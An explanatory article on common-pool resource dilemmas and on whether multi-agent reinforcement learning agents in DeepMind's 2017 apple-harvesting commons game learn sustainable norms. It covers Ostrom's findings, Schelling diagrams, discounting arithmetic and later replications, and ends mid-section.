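# Common-pool resource use by multi-agent reinforcement learning agents, and whether they learn sustainable norms

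## What is a common-pool resource problem, and what would count as a sustainable norm?

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. The usual examples are fisheries, pastures, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation systems. Each user keeps what they take, but the damage to the resource affects everyone, so users can ruin a resource that might have supported them all indefinitely. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, using formal models, field studies and laboratory experiments.

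A newer method, from computer science, is to study the problem with artificial agents that learn. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), a group based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, put a dozen agents into a simulated world with a resource that regrows, and let each agent learn by trial and error to raise its own reward. Nobody told the agents to spare the resource. Researchers have since run many variants of this experiment to see whether the group depletes the resource or comes to use it at a rate that the resource can sustain.

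A fish stock can survive because the fishers are few or clumsy, because each fisher has settled into a pattern that fits what the others do, or because the fishers hold one another to a standard. Only the last of these is a norm, so the stock's survival alone does not show that the fishers have one.

### The resource and its users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, traced the difficulty to a combination of two properties. Trees or fish that one user harvests are gone for everyone else, as with private goods such as bread. But it is hard to exclude anyone, as with public goods such as national defence. Someone who cuts back therefore shares the benefit with people who did not, and users who would hold back if others did may refuse to make that sacrifice for free riders.

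"Common-pool" describes the resource, not its owner. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) pointed out that such a resource may belong to a government, a private person, a community or nobody. A pasture that a village manages and one that nobody manages are the same kind of good under very different rules.

The stock is the amount of the resource that exists at a given time, and the flow is the number of new units it yields per unit of time. Appropriation is the taking of units, as opposed to maintaining or supplying the resource. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* (Gardner, Ostrom and Walker, 1990) states that a renewable resource lasts as long as users withdraw no more than its natural replacement rate. For example, if a lake has 100 fish and their number grows by 10% a year, fishers can catch 10 a year indefinitely. If they catch 15, the stock falls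 to 95 and next year's growth falls to 9.5, so a second catch of 15 reduces the stock by 5.5 instead of 5.

Not every shared resource poses a dilemma. Gardner and his co-authors used that word only for cases where the users' actual strategies leave them worse off than some feasible alternative would. When demand is low or harvesting is expensive, many people can draw on the same pool with little harm, so the resource's survival under those conditions is not evidence of cooperation.

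### The prediction, and what happened in the field

H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model of a fishery gave the problem its standard economic form. Economists use "rent" for what a resource earns beyond what the same boats and labour would earn elsewhere. In an open fishery, boats keep arriving as long as there is any rent, because each new skipper considers his own catch but not how much he reduces everyone else's. Entry stops when the rent is gone, though there may still be fish.

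Garrett Hardin's widely read 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought the users could not solve this problem by themselves. Some readers concluded that a central government should impose rules, and others that the commons should be divided into private plots.

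Ostrom objected that people who share a resource often do avoid ruining it. Her group screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources and coded the few that recorded who the users were, what they did, what rules they had and how the resource fared. Ostrom reported that 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and that the other 11 had no organisation. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. The cases are a sample of what anthropologists and others had chosen to write about, so we cannot infer from the proportions how common success is in general. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that ruin is inevitable in every open commons, and the cases provide them.

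Ostrom's group found that behaviour came close to Hardin's pessimistic prediction where users did not know each other, could not communicate effectively and so could not develop agreements or sanctions. The communities that organised themselves had rules about who counted as a user and how to divide the flow of the resource, people who monitored the users, and local punishment for those who broke the rules. Long-lived systems tended to punish first offences lightly and repeat offences more heavily. The group found no cases of a "grim trigger", a threat to abandon all restraint forever after a single breach, though theorists had often supposed that users would deter overuse this way.

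### A commons in the laboratory

Many factors vary at once in the field. To isolate the temptation to overuse a resource, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, ran experiments with a game based on Gordon's model and simple enough to solve by hand. *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents* (Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett, 2000) gives the parameters of this series of experiments. *Investment Game*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook, gives the payoffs in cents for a later version with the same numbers.

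Eight users each receive tokens, 10 in one version and 25 in another. A token that a user keeps out of the pool earns a fixed 5 cents, like an hour of wage work in town. Tokens in the pool are like hours spent fishing. If the eight users together invest X tokens, the pool yields 23X − 0.25X² cents, which they share in proportion to what each put in. One token in the pool therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents, or, net of the 5 cents it would have earned outside,

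18 − 0.25X cents.

Every token that anyone adds lowers the return on every token already there by a quarter of a cent. The group's total net earnings are X(18 − 0.25X), which peak at X = 36, with 324 cents. That is 4.5 tokens per user. (Real players would have to invest whole tokens, but the half makes the sums symmetrical.)

Suppose everyone is at 4.5 tokens and one user adds one more. She gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven lose about 7.9 cents in total, a little over a cent each. The group is worse off by a quarter of a cent, but she will still add the token if she cares only about her own earnings.

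The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. If the others invest Y tokens in all, a user who invests x earns x(18 − 0.25(x + Y)), which is highest when 18 − 0.25Y − 0.5x = 0. When all eight users do the same, Y is 7x, so x is 8. The total is then 64 tokens and the group earns 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. With n users, the total is 72n/(n + 1) tokens. A sole owner invests the optimal 36. As n grows, the total approaches 72, where the net return on a token is zero and all the rent is lost, as in Gordon's open fishery.

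Communication should change nothing on this theory, since a promise to invest 4.5 binds nobody. (Actual people overinvested when they could not talk, and did better when they could.)

### The Schelling diagram

One can draw the whole dilemma as two lines. A Schelling diagram, which takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling, reduces each player's options to two and plots the payoff from each option against the number of other players who choose one of them. Let restraint mean investing 4.5 tokens and heavy use mean investing 8. The laboratory game then gives these net earnings, in cents:

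| Other users who restrain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I invest 8 | 16 | 23 | 30 | 37 | 44 | 51 | 58 | 65 |
| I invest 4.5 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 20.8 | 24.8 | 28.7 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 40.5 |

Both lines rise to the right because each user's restraint benefits everyone, but the line for heavy use is always higher. If the other seven users restrain, heavy use earns 65 cents and restraint earns 40.5. If none of them do, heavy use earns 16 cents and restraint earns 12.9. Each user therefore earns more from heavy use whatever the others do, yet all eight would be better off if everyone restrained, earning 40.5 cents each instead of 16. The gain from heavy use also grows as more of the others restrain, from about 3 cents when none do to 24.5 cents when all seven do, so members have the strongest reason to defect when the group has nearly solved its problem.

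If the line for heavy use stays above the line for restraint throughout a Schelling diagram, the game is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Gardner and colleagues warned against assuming that every commons has this structure. In a game of Chicken, a player gains by taking when the others hold back, but would rather do the necessary work alone than see it left undone. They borrow the example of two farmers who depend on the same flood dikes, either of whom would repair them if the other refused. In an Assurance game, each player prefers to contribute only if the others do. The lines cross in both of these games, but in opposite directions.

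The difference matters for norms because punishment can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into an Assurance game. Suppose we add a rule to the laboratory game that each restrained user takes 5 cents from every heavy user, at no cost to himself. A heavy user among seven restrained users now earns 65 − 35 = 30 cents, less than the 40.5 he would earn from restraint. If nobody else is restrained, nobody can fine him, and heavy use still earns more, 16 cents against 12.9. Restraint earns more once at least two of the others are restrained. A group could therefore get stuck with everyone using heavily or with everyone restrained, and the members of a restrained group would stay restrained purely out of self-interest.

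The condition "at no cost" matters because, if fining takes effort or money, each user would rather leave it to someone else, and so will free-ride on punishment too.

### From one choice to a learning agent

The laboratory game has a flow but hardly a stock. However much the players overinvest in one round, the same investments yield the same returns in the next. Gardner and his co-authors noticed early that most analyses of repeated games hold payoffs constant in this way, whereas describing the destruction of a fishery requires payoffs that depend on what the users have already done.

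The token game also leaves out space. In one successful fishery, the rules dealt mostly with who would fish at which spot, because some spots were much better than others and fishermen lost out by fighting over them. Players in the game choose only a number of tokens, so they have no spots to defend or share. The equilibrium calculation also leaves out how people arrive at their choices. It assumes that players already know the payoffs and respond to them perfectly, while real fishers and experimental subjects learn by trying things.

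Perolat and colleagues built their model around these omissions. They claimed only that it simplified different things than game theory does, not that it was more realistic. The model is a partially observed Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, which includes the positions of the agents and the resource. Each agent sees part of that state, called its observation, and picks an action. The actions, together with chance, determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. The game is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

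An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, usually as a set of probabilities over actions. Learning means changing the policy so as to increase the agent's expected discounted return, which for agent i, with the present step numbered 0, is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \gamma^3 r_{i,3} + \cdots\right]$$

Each r is the reward that agent i gets at the numbered step, which depends on the state at that step and on what all the agents do. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The 𝔼 stands for the average over chance, including the randomness in the agents' own policies. The formula therefore gives the total reward that agent i can expect to collect, given how all the agents act, with later rewards counted for less. The sum doesn't include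 the other agents' rewards or the health of the stock, which can matter to agent i only through their effect on the rewards it will collect itself.

An agent may overharvest because it discounts future rewards heavily or because rivals may take what it leaves, and an experimenter who wants to study the commons has to know which. For example, an agent might choose between taking a fish worth 1 now and leaving it to breed, which puts two fish in its place after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, those two fish are worth about 1.21 today, so a lone agent should wait. With a discount factor of 0.98, they are worth about 0.73, so even a lone agent should take the fish at once. If other agents share the lake and the first agent has only an even chance of catching the two fish, the value of waiting at 0.99 falls to about 0.6, and the agent should again take the fish at once.

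In the 2017 model and many of its successors, the agents are independent learners. Each one learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment, with no built-in representation of their goals or of the fact that they are learning too. The usual single-agent learning methods assume a fixed environment, but each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their policies. Independent learners are a fairly good model of Hardin's herdsmen because they start with no shared history or agreements, and often have no way to make agreements. These conditions are close to the sparse setting in which Ostrom's group found that the pessimistic prediction held.

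### Survival, convention and norm

Gardner and his co-authors distinguished between users who coordinate by gradually learning strategies that leave everyone better off and users who coordinate by deliberately changing the rules. Reinforcement learners can only coordinate by learning, unless the experimenter gives them a way to make rules. If the resource is still there after a long period of training, the agents may have learned any of several things, and the state of the stock is not enough to determine which.

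A surviving stock is the weakest evidence of a sustainable norm, because it only requires agents to harvest less than regrows. That can happen because the agents are bad at harvesting, because there are too few of them to do damage, or because some agents keep the others away. Showing restraint requires an agent that could take more, meaning it is next to the resource, has learned to harvest and is not blocked by others, but leaves some units unharvested. Even that may be self-interest, as when a lone agent leaves fish to breed.

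A convention is a regular pattern that each agent follows because the others follow it. Driving on the left is one example. A rota for fishing spots is another, since any rota will work if all the boats keep to the same one. A convention can be unsustainable, as when a fleet always starts at dawn and fishes until nothing is left. Because a convention depends on what others do, an experimenter can test for one by placing a trained agent among partners who ignore the pattern. If the agent was following a convention, its behaviour should change once it has had the chance to notice or to learn. If it goes on conserving the stock whatever its partners do, it has a fixed habit, which may still be useful, and the group's good result is the combined effect of many such habits.

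A norm is a shared standard of conduct whose breach other members of the group disapprove of or punish. Simulated agents can rarely show disapproval except through a sanction, an act that makes another agent worse off in response to its conduct. The evidence for a norm therefore has to come mostly from who sanctions whom, and when. If agents have a norm against overuse, they should sanction a neighbour that has just overharvested more often than one that has not, when both are equally close and the resource is equally scarce. Attacks alongside a healthy stock are not enough, because an agent that drives off whoever is nearest the food is competing for it, even if the resource benefits from having fewer harvesters. The sanctions should also help maintain restraint, so restraint should decay if agents keep learning after losing the ability to punish.

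An effective norm produces very little punishment because hardly any agents break it. A group that rarely punishes might therefore have a strong norm or none at all. Researchers can find out which by introducing an agent that overharvests and observing whether the existing agents respond to it specifically.

A sustainable norm should also survive turnover in the group. The fishing communities in Ostrom's cases outlived their founders, and newcomers had to learn the rules from people who enforced them. Simulated agents keep repeating their behaviour after an experimenter stops training them, so that repetition is not evidence of a norm. A better test is to replace a few members at a time with agents that are still learning and have not encountered the norm. If the newcomers learn restraint because residents sanction overuse, and then sanction later arrivals themselves, the norm no longer depends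 on the agents that first learned it.

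## What happens when self-interested learning agents share a resource?

Perolat and colleagues' commons game is a simple video game on a grid. Twelve agents move around an open field where apples grow. An agent picks an apple by stepping onto its square and receives a reward of 1. Nothing else in the game adds to or subtracts from an agent's reward.

### The commons game

At every step, each agent can move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam in the direction it faces. The beam is five squares wide and "tags" any agent in its path, removing it from the game for 25 steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the tagged agent can't pick apples while it is away, and the attacker loses picking time to chasing and aiming.

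A picked apple can grow back on the same square. Its chance of doing so at each step depends on how many other apples stand within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The mean wait for an apple to regrow is one divided by its chance of regrowing at each step, if the neighbouring apples stay where they are. Once the last apple in an area is gone, nothing grows there until the field resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

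Under this rule, unlike in the laboratory token game, the rate of regrowth depends on how much of the resource is left. In a thick patch, ten empty squares with more than four apples near each produce about one new apple per step. If agents strip the patch until it has twenty empty squares with only one or two apples near each, production falls to 0.2 apples per step, even though there is twice as much room for apples to grow. A sensible owner would pick from the thick parts and leave isolated apples alone. In a shared field, though, an agent that leaves an isolated apple gives up a sure reward, and whoever is nearby later gets the benefit.

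The caption to the main results gives the beam's length as 10 squares, but the appendix gives 20, so anyone rebuilding the game has to guess how far it reaches. The longer beam would cover 100 squares instead of 50 and let an agent hit anything it can see directly ahead.

### The learners

Each agent trains its own deep Q-network, or DQN, a method that DeepMind had earlier used to learn Atari video games. The agent's observation is a small colour picture of the field, reaching 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. The agent itself appears in blue and all the others in red. A neural network takes in the picture and estimates, for each of the eight actions, a quantity written Q(o, a). This is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a on seeing picture o and then always chooses the action that it rates highest. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

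$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(o', b)$$

where r is the reward that the agent has just received, o′ is the next picture, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an apple now. (Perolat and colleagues print this formula without the γ, presumably by mistake, since they give its value in the appendix.)

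Each agent picks one of the eight actions at random with probability ε, because an agent that always took the action it rated highest would never find out about the others. At the start of training ε is 1, so the agents' behaviour is entirely random, and it falls steadily to 0.1. Even a fully trained agent therefore fires its beam by chance about once every 80 steps.

The network used by Perolat and colleagues has only two hidden layers of 32 units. In comments published by the NIPS machine-learning conference, an anonymous reviewer remarked that this is hardly "deep" and that a linear approximation would probably have worked. That may well be right, but the results could stand even if a simpler learner would also have produced them.

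A more important limit for the study of norms is that an agent's choice depends only on what it currently observes. The agent has no memory of earlier steps and all its neighbours look the same, so it cannot identify which of them stripped a patch a moment ago.

### Four measures of a group

Researchers can track a single agent's learning by its reward, but in a group, every agent can become more skilful while all of them collect less. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures of how the whole group is doing. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the number of apples that agent i collects. The measures below are defined for a single episode, and the reported values are averages over episodes.

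Efficiency is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that compares every agent's takings with every other's. If G is the total number of apples that the group collects, equality is

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2NG}\sum_{i,\,j} |R_i - R_j|$$

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, where tᵢ is the average step number at which agent i does so:

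$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

Peace is the average number of agents in play, where bᵢ is the number of steps that agent i spends in time-out:

$$P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i$$

Suppose two agents play for 100 steps. Anna collects 30 apples, on average at step 60. Ben collects 10, on average at step 20, and spends 25 steps in time-out after Anna tags him. Efficiency is 40/100, or 0.4 apples per step. The equality formula counts the 20-apple difference between them once in each direction, which gives 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. Sustainability is (60 + 20)/2 = 40. Peace is 2 − 25/100 = 1.75, the average number of agents in play.

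In a 1,000-step episode, agents that pick apples at a steady rate have a sustainability of about 500, or about 250 if the apples run out halfway. The measure depends on when agents eat and not on how many apples they leave, so agents too unskilled to find many apples can score as well as agents that hold back. None of the four measures records who tagged whom or what the tagged agent had been doing, so a group with a norm against overuse could get the same scores as a group that fights habitually.

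### One agent, then twelve

Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent on a small map where even a player moving at random sometimes picks every apple. The agent's returns rose steadily, and it learned a near-optimal route that kept the apples growing. So DQN can learn restraint from this kind of image with this discount factor, at least when the agent keeps the whole benefit. The result is an imperfect control for the group experiment, which used a much larger field designed so that one agent could not strip it but several together easily could.

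With twelve agents on the large field, learning went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

Naivety lasted for about 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever they bumped into. They were so bad at it that the apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected almost as much as it ever would. Gradually they learned to head for the thick patches. They also more or less stopped tagging, which brought no benefit while there were apples for everyone. (Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because an agent acting entirely at random fires its beam on one step in eight, and the random share of its actions was shrinking.)

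Then the agents became too good at picking. From about episode 900 they harvested faster than the apples could regrow, and both sustainability and efficiency fell sharply. In a recording of episode 1,100 the field is bare about 500 steps in, and the agents spend the rest of the episode with nothing to collect. At the lowest point the group gathered less than half as many apples per episode as it had when it moved at random. (Perolat and colleagues describe the recorded episode as 1,100 steps long, although they say elsewhere that episodes last 1,000.)

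The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that tagging a rival stopped it from taking an apple they could then take themselves. At first they did this only when apples were scarce, but as training continued they did it even as apples became more plentiful. Peace declined steadily while efficiency and sustainability recovered, both ending slightly above their levels before the collapse. In a recording of episode 3,900, apples remain on the field throughout.

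After thousands of episodes of learning, the group does only a little better than it did early on, when its members could barely find an apple. The agents learned to harvest much more effectively, but then learned to spend a good part of their time stopping one another from harvesting.

### How fighting saves the apples

Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tagging action disabled. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the field before the episode ended. Without tagging, the agents did not learn another solution that worked as well.

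They attribute the difference to tagging, which reduces the effective population. Agents in time-out don't eat apples, so if enough are away at any moment, the rest can pick as they please without taking more than regrows.

A rough calculation shows how much tagging this requires. Suppose that tagging keeps four of the twelve agents away on average, leaving eight. (Eight is only an example, since Perolat and colleagues give no such figure in their text.) Over 1,000 steps, four absent agents make 4,000 agent-steps of absence. Each tag removes an agent for 25 steps, so the group needs about 160 tags per episode, or roughly one every six steps. On average, each agent is tagged about 13 times and misses a third of the episode.

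For the agents in play this is not a frantic rate of fire. Eight of them over 1,000 steps have 8,000 steps of play between them, so each needs to hit somebody only once every 50 steps. In general, if each active agent scores one hit every k steps, the average number in play is

$$\frac{N}{1 + 25/k}$$

which gives 8 when k is 50, and 6 when k is 25.

Losing four agents can matter a great deal because apples regrow more slowly as a patch thins. The thick patch described earlier produced about one apple per step from its ten empty squares. If twelve agents each pick an apple there every ten steps, they take 1.2 per step, so the patch thins and its regrowth slows. Eight agents picking at the same rate take 0.8 per step, and the patch stays thick.

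The timing of the tags matters too. An empty square has a 93% chance of refilling during a single 25-step time-out if it is in a thick patch, but a 22% chance if only one or two apples are left nearby. Tagging therefore does little to help the apples recover if agents do it only when food is nearly gone. This may be why the stock recovered as agents began to tag each other also when apples were plentiful, even though there seems to be less reason to fight then.

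The run without tagging proves that the beam matters, but not that it works only by thinning the population. Agents might also have learned to avoid places where they were likely to be tagged, which would have let the apples there recover. In a related experiment, one armed agent among eleven unarmed ones took over part of the field and kept its apples healthy. A cleaner test would be to train eight agents without beams on the same field, or to remove agents at random for as long as tagging did. If sustainability recovered equally well, thinning alone could explain the effect. Perolat and colleagues reported neither run, so although the effective-population explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic, they did not separate it from learned avoidance.

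### Who gains from tagging

Perolat and colleagues examined the agents' incentives by reducing the game to a single choice between a policy that uses the beam and one that doesn't. They simulated groups with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers and plotted the average return of each type in a Schelling diagram.

After 500 episodes of training, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of every other agent, tagger or non-tagger. This makes sense if taggers at that stage mainly kept a few agents away from the apples.

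After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice for a self-interested agent, and the only Nash equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. But the group's average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, although one conference reviewer read the peak on the same plot as six of each.

Externalities also became more complicated late in training. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each further switch from tagging to non-tagging helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. Perolat and colleagues don't explain why. Taggers probably benefit from having fewer rivals who can tag them, while non-taggers suffer because more of them are depleting the same part of the field.

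In the commons game, an agent that tags a rival gets more apples for itself, so agents don't leave tagging to others, and the group ends up with too much of it. Punishment usually has the opposite problem, in which agents rely on others to punish and the group gets too little. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) discusses this as the second-order free-rider problem. Any benefit of tagging to the apple stock is a side effect. An agent would have as much reason to tag a careful harvester as a reckless one if both stood between it and an apple.

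The diagram shows that "all tag" is an equilibrium when agents can choose only between the tagging and non-tagging policies they had learned. A third policy, such as tagging only agents that take the last apple in a patch, might earn more than either and might leave the group better off.

### Whether trial and error is enough

Perolat and colleagues suggested in their published conclusion that trial-and-error learning, without advanced cognitive capabilities, "may sometimes be sufficient" for a group to use a commons effectively. They pointed out that nonhuman organisms also solve such problems. Their submitted draft seems to have gone further. A reviewer quoted a sentence from it, which does not appear in the published conclusion, suggesting that simple adaptation and the structure of the resource might matter more than previously appreciated. The reviewer objected that no behavioural economist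 would ignore either.

One good example is enough to show that the recovery sometimes happens, but it is harder to establish how often. A reviewer asked how many training runs the main curves averaged over and what the shading around them meant, and the published caption gives neither. That reviewer and another also asked for the code. Without the original code, later researchers had to rebuild the game or use other people's versions, and their results are mixed.

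Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, report that they reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN, although their plot covers a single run. Agents they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer and now more common method, also learned to overharvest, but never recovered, however long they trained and whatever settings the researchers tried.

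Caftory and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO learns only from games played with the agents' current policies, so once every agent is greedy, they experience only a depleted field. DQN also learns from stored experiences, some of which date from when apples were plentiful. Exploration may matter too. The DQN agents of 2017 had nearly stopped tagging by the end of the first phase and had to rediscover it. They always had some chance of doing so because a tenth of their actions remained random, whereas a PPO agent can learn to fire so rarely that it hardly ever experiences the effect of a tag. Nobody has tested either explanation in this game. One way to test the second would be to give the PPO agents a permanent share of random actions and check whether the recovery returns.

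DQN does not guarantee a recovery either. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent DQN agents in a version of the game with the same kind of time-out beam, as a baseline for a study of reputation. Averaged over ten runs, their harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then fell to roughly 50. Sustainability declined steadily from about 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery, although the comparison runs lasted more than 5,000 episodes, well beyond the point at which the 2017 agents began to recover. Wu used fewer agents and a different implementation, and the agents could see only five squares in each direction, which makes rivals harder to spot and hit. It isn't clear which difference was responsible.

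The collapse is much better established than the recovery. It happened in the original experiment, in the DQN replication, with PPO and in Wu's ten runs. The recovery happened in the original experiment and in one later run. A group can recover through trial and error, but whether it does seems to depend on details of the learning method and the set-up that have little to do with fisheries or pastures.

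### A norm, or a thinner crowd

The group trained in 2017 passes the weakest test from the previous section because its resource stock survives. This result doesn't show whether the agents limited their harvesting, followed a convention or enforced a norm.

There is little sign that the twelve agents held back. Perolat and colleagues' own explanation is that agents in play can harvest less carefully when others are in time-out, because fewer agents are taking apples. A lone agent leaves apples unpicked because it will come back for them. The twelve agents may have learned some of this too, but none of the published measures distinguishes an agent that passes up an apple from one that isn't there to take it.

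Tagging doesn't look like a convention either. In the Schelling diagram from late in training, it earns an agent the most reward whatever the other agents do, so the agent has reason to tag regardless of what it expects them to do.

For tagging to enforce a norm, agents would have to aim it at overharvesters. Perolat and colleagues report that agents first tagged each other when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful, but not whom they tagged. The design makes selective punishment very difficult in any case. An agent without memory can react to where a rival is standing now, perhaps next to an isolated apple, but not to what the rival took a moment ago. Since all the other agents look alike, it can't pick out an offender that has moved in among its neighbours. The agents could at most have learned to tag whoever was near the food. One reviewer suggested letting agents see whether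 a neighbour was a tagger, to find out whether they would form alliances or avoid each other.

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, tried something similar. They rebuilt the game with ten agents and gave each agent a reputation score that the others could see. An agent's score fell when it picked an apple, most of all an isolated one, and rose when it passed an apple without taking it. Agents could now have learned to tag only those that picked greedily, but it was unclear whether they did, and the scores had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality. The project was small, with one trial for each condition, and the team suspected that their agents behaved too much alike for reputations to be useful. Still, missing information was probably not the only thing that kept tagging from becoming a norm. Agents also need an incentive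 to base their tagging on what others have done, and their rewards gave them none, at least in the short run.

Dougherty and colleagues also objected to calling the 2017 outcome a solution, because no one would want to copy a group that conserves its fish by violently keeping some of the fishers away. They acknowledged that Perolat and colleagues were describing what learning agents do, not recommending it. Perolat and colleagues themselves put "solved" in quotation marks when they wrote that the agents had overcome the tragedy by reducing their effective numbers.

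Limiting the number of users is one of the oldest ways to protect a commons, and the successful communities that Ostrom studied had rules about who counted as a user. A fishery that issues eight licences to twelve applicants also reduces the effective population. But the licence holders and the people they shut out know the rule, and someone can break it. In the commons game, no agent has a recognised right to be on the field. Whichever agent fires first removes the other for 25 steps, after which the victim returns and may do the same to its attacker.

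Perolat and colleagues acknowledged that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus, think about one another's thoughts or appeal to local officials, as people who share a resource do. In 2019, Leibo and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, wrote that this model and similar ones contained "hints of emergent institutions". They defined an institution as a system of rules, norms or beliefs that sets the terms on which individuals interact. "Hints" is generous for the 2017 game, and the example they described, in which some agents policed those who overexploited the resource, came from a later experiment with different incentives.

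The 2017 result would have been easier to interpret if the agents had sanctioned one another with fines instead of time-outs. In the experiments with human players on which the game was modelled, participants could pay to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a time-out and argued that this was more realistic because it has an effect within the game and not just on the scores. A reviewer could not see why it was more realistic rather than just a different incentive, and asked for a comparison. A time-out may deter an agent from overharvesting, but it also takes the agent off the field, so the apples recover whether or not the agent is deterred. A fined agent can keep picking, so if the apples recover after fines, some agents must be picking less.

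## Which properties of the resource and the learners decide whether it survives?

In the commons game, a single agent alone in its field learned to keep the apples growing, while twelve agents sharing a field and using the same learning method stripped it. Much of the difference comes from what a future apple is worth to an agent now, which depends on the agent's patience, how fast apples regrow and who else might eat them.

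### The value of leaving an apple

One can work out this value by hand. (What follows is arithmetic from the 2017 rules, not an experimental result.) Suppose an empty square has a chance p of refilling at each step, and an agent picks the new apple as soon as it appears. With a discount factor of γ, the new apple is worth

$$v = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

of an apple now. At γ = 0.99, this gives:

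| Chance of regrowth per step | Worth now to a sole user | Worth now to each of twelve users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The last column assumes that all twelve are equally likely to get the apple.

All these values are below 1, so one regrown apple never justifies leaving a ripe one. Leaving it can still be worthwhile because a standing apple lets the empty squares around it refill repeatedly. To a sole user, all the future apples from an empty square with a 0.01 chance of refilling are worth γp/(1 − γ), or 0.99 apples. An isolated apple with two empty squares beside it therefore protects a future harvest worth 1.98 apples, so a sole user should leave it. If twelve agents share that harvest equally, each share is worth 0.165 apples, so any of them should eat the ripe apple at once.

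An agent in a group has less reason to leave an apple than an agent on its own, because it can't stop the others from eating it. If another agent takes the apple with probability h at each step, the first agent's effective discount factor is its original one multiplied by 1 − h. With h = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.891. The later crops from each empty square are then worth 0.08 apples, even if the agent gets all of them. A patient agent among greedy rivals should therefore behave much like an impatient agent on its own.

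### Learning what a harvest costs

These calculations assume that the agent knows how apples regrow and how its rivals behave, but a learner has to discover both from its own rewards.

The first difficulty is that the agent gets its reward for eating an apple immediately, but the resulting loss is an apple that fails to appear perhaps 100 steps later. Even if the agent leaves the last apple in a thin patch, a given empty square nearby has a 78% chance of still being empty after 25 steps. So in most short stretches of experience, the only difference between eating the apple and leaving it is the reward of 1 for eating it. Q-learning also updates each value estimate from the estimate for the next step, so a loss 100 steps away affects the estimate for the original harvest only through a long chain of updates. An agent may therefore overharvest even if its discount factor gives future apples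 plenty of weight.

The second difficulty is that the other agents are learning too, which researchers call non-stationarity. Early in training, an unpicked apple usually survives because the other agents seldom find it. Later, they strip the patch within a few steps. If h rises from nearly 0 to 0.1, the value of the crops from each empty square falls from 0.99 to 0.08, even though the regrowth rule hasn't changed. What an agent learned about restraint a few hundred episodes ago may be badly out of date. Perolat and colleagues acknowledged that putting several independent learners together breaks the Markov assumption that Q-learning depends on.

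Non-stationarity also makes it hard to recover from overuse. Each agent would gain more from restraint if all twelve held back together, but an agent exploring on its own can only try holding back while the others don't.

### Patience when the resource can collapse

Joosten (2011), in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, modelled fishers who choose between a harmless technology and one that brings large catches now but smaller ones later. Even in the same fishery, they can face different social dilemmas depending on how they discount the future.

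Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, studied how patience affects cooperation when a shared environment can collapse. Barfuss (2024) derives the conditions for cooperation between two users in *Dynamic Interactions*, a chapter of his University of Bonn course notes. In his model, the environment is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, each user chooses every year whether to pay 5 into a common fund, which grows by 20% and is then split equally. Each user gains 1 if both pay and 0 if neither does. If only one pays, that user loses 2 and the other gains 3.

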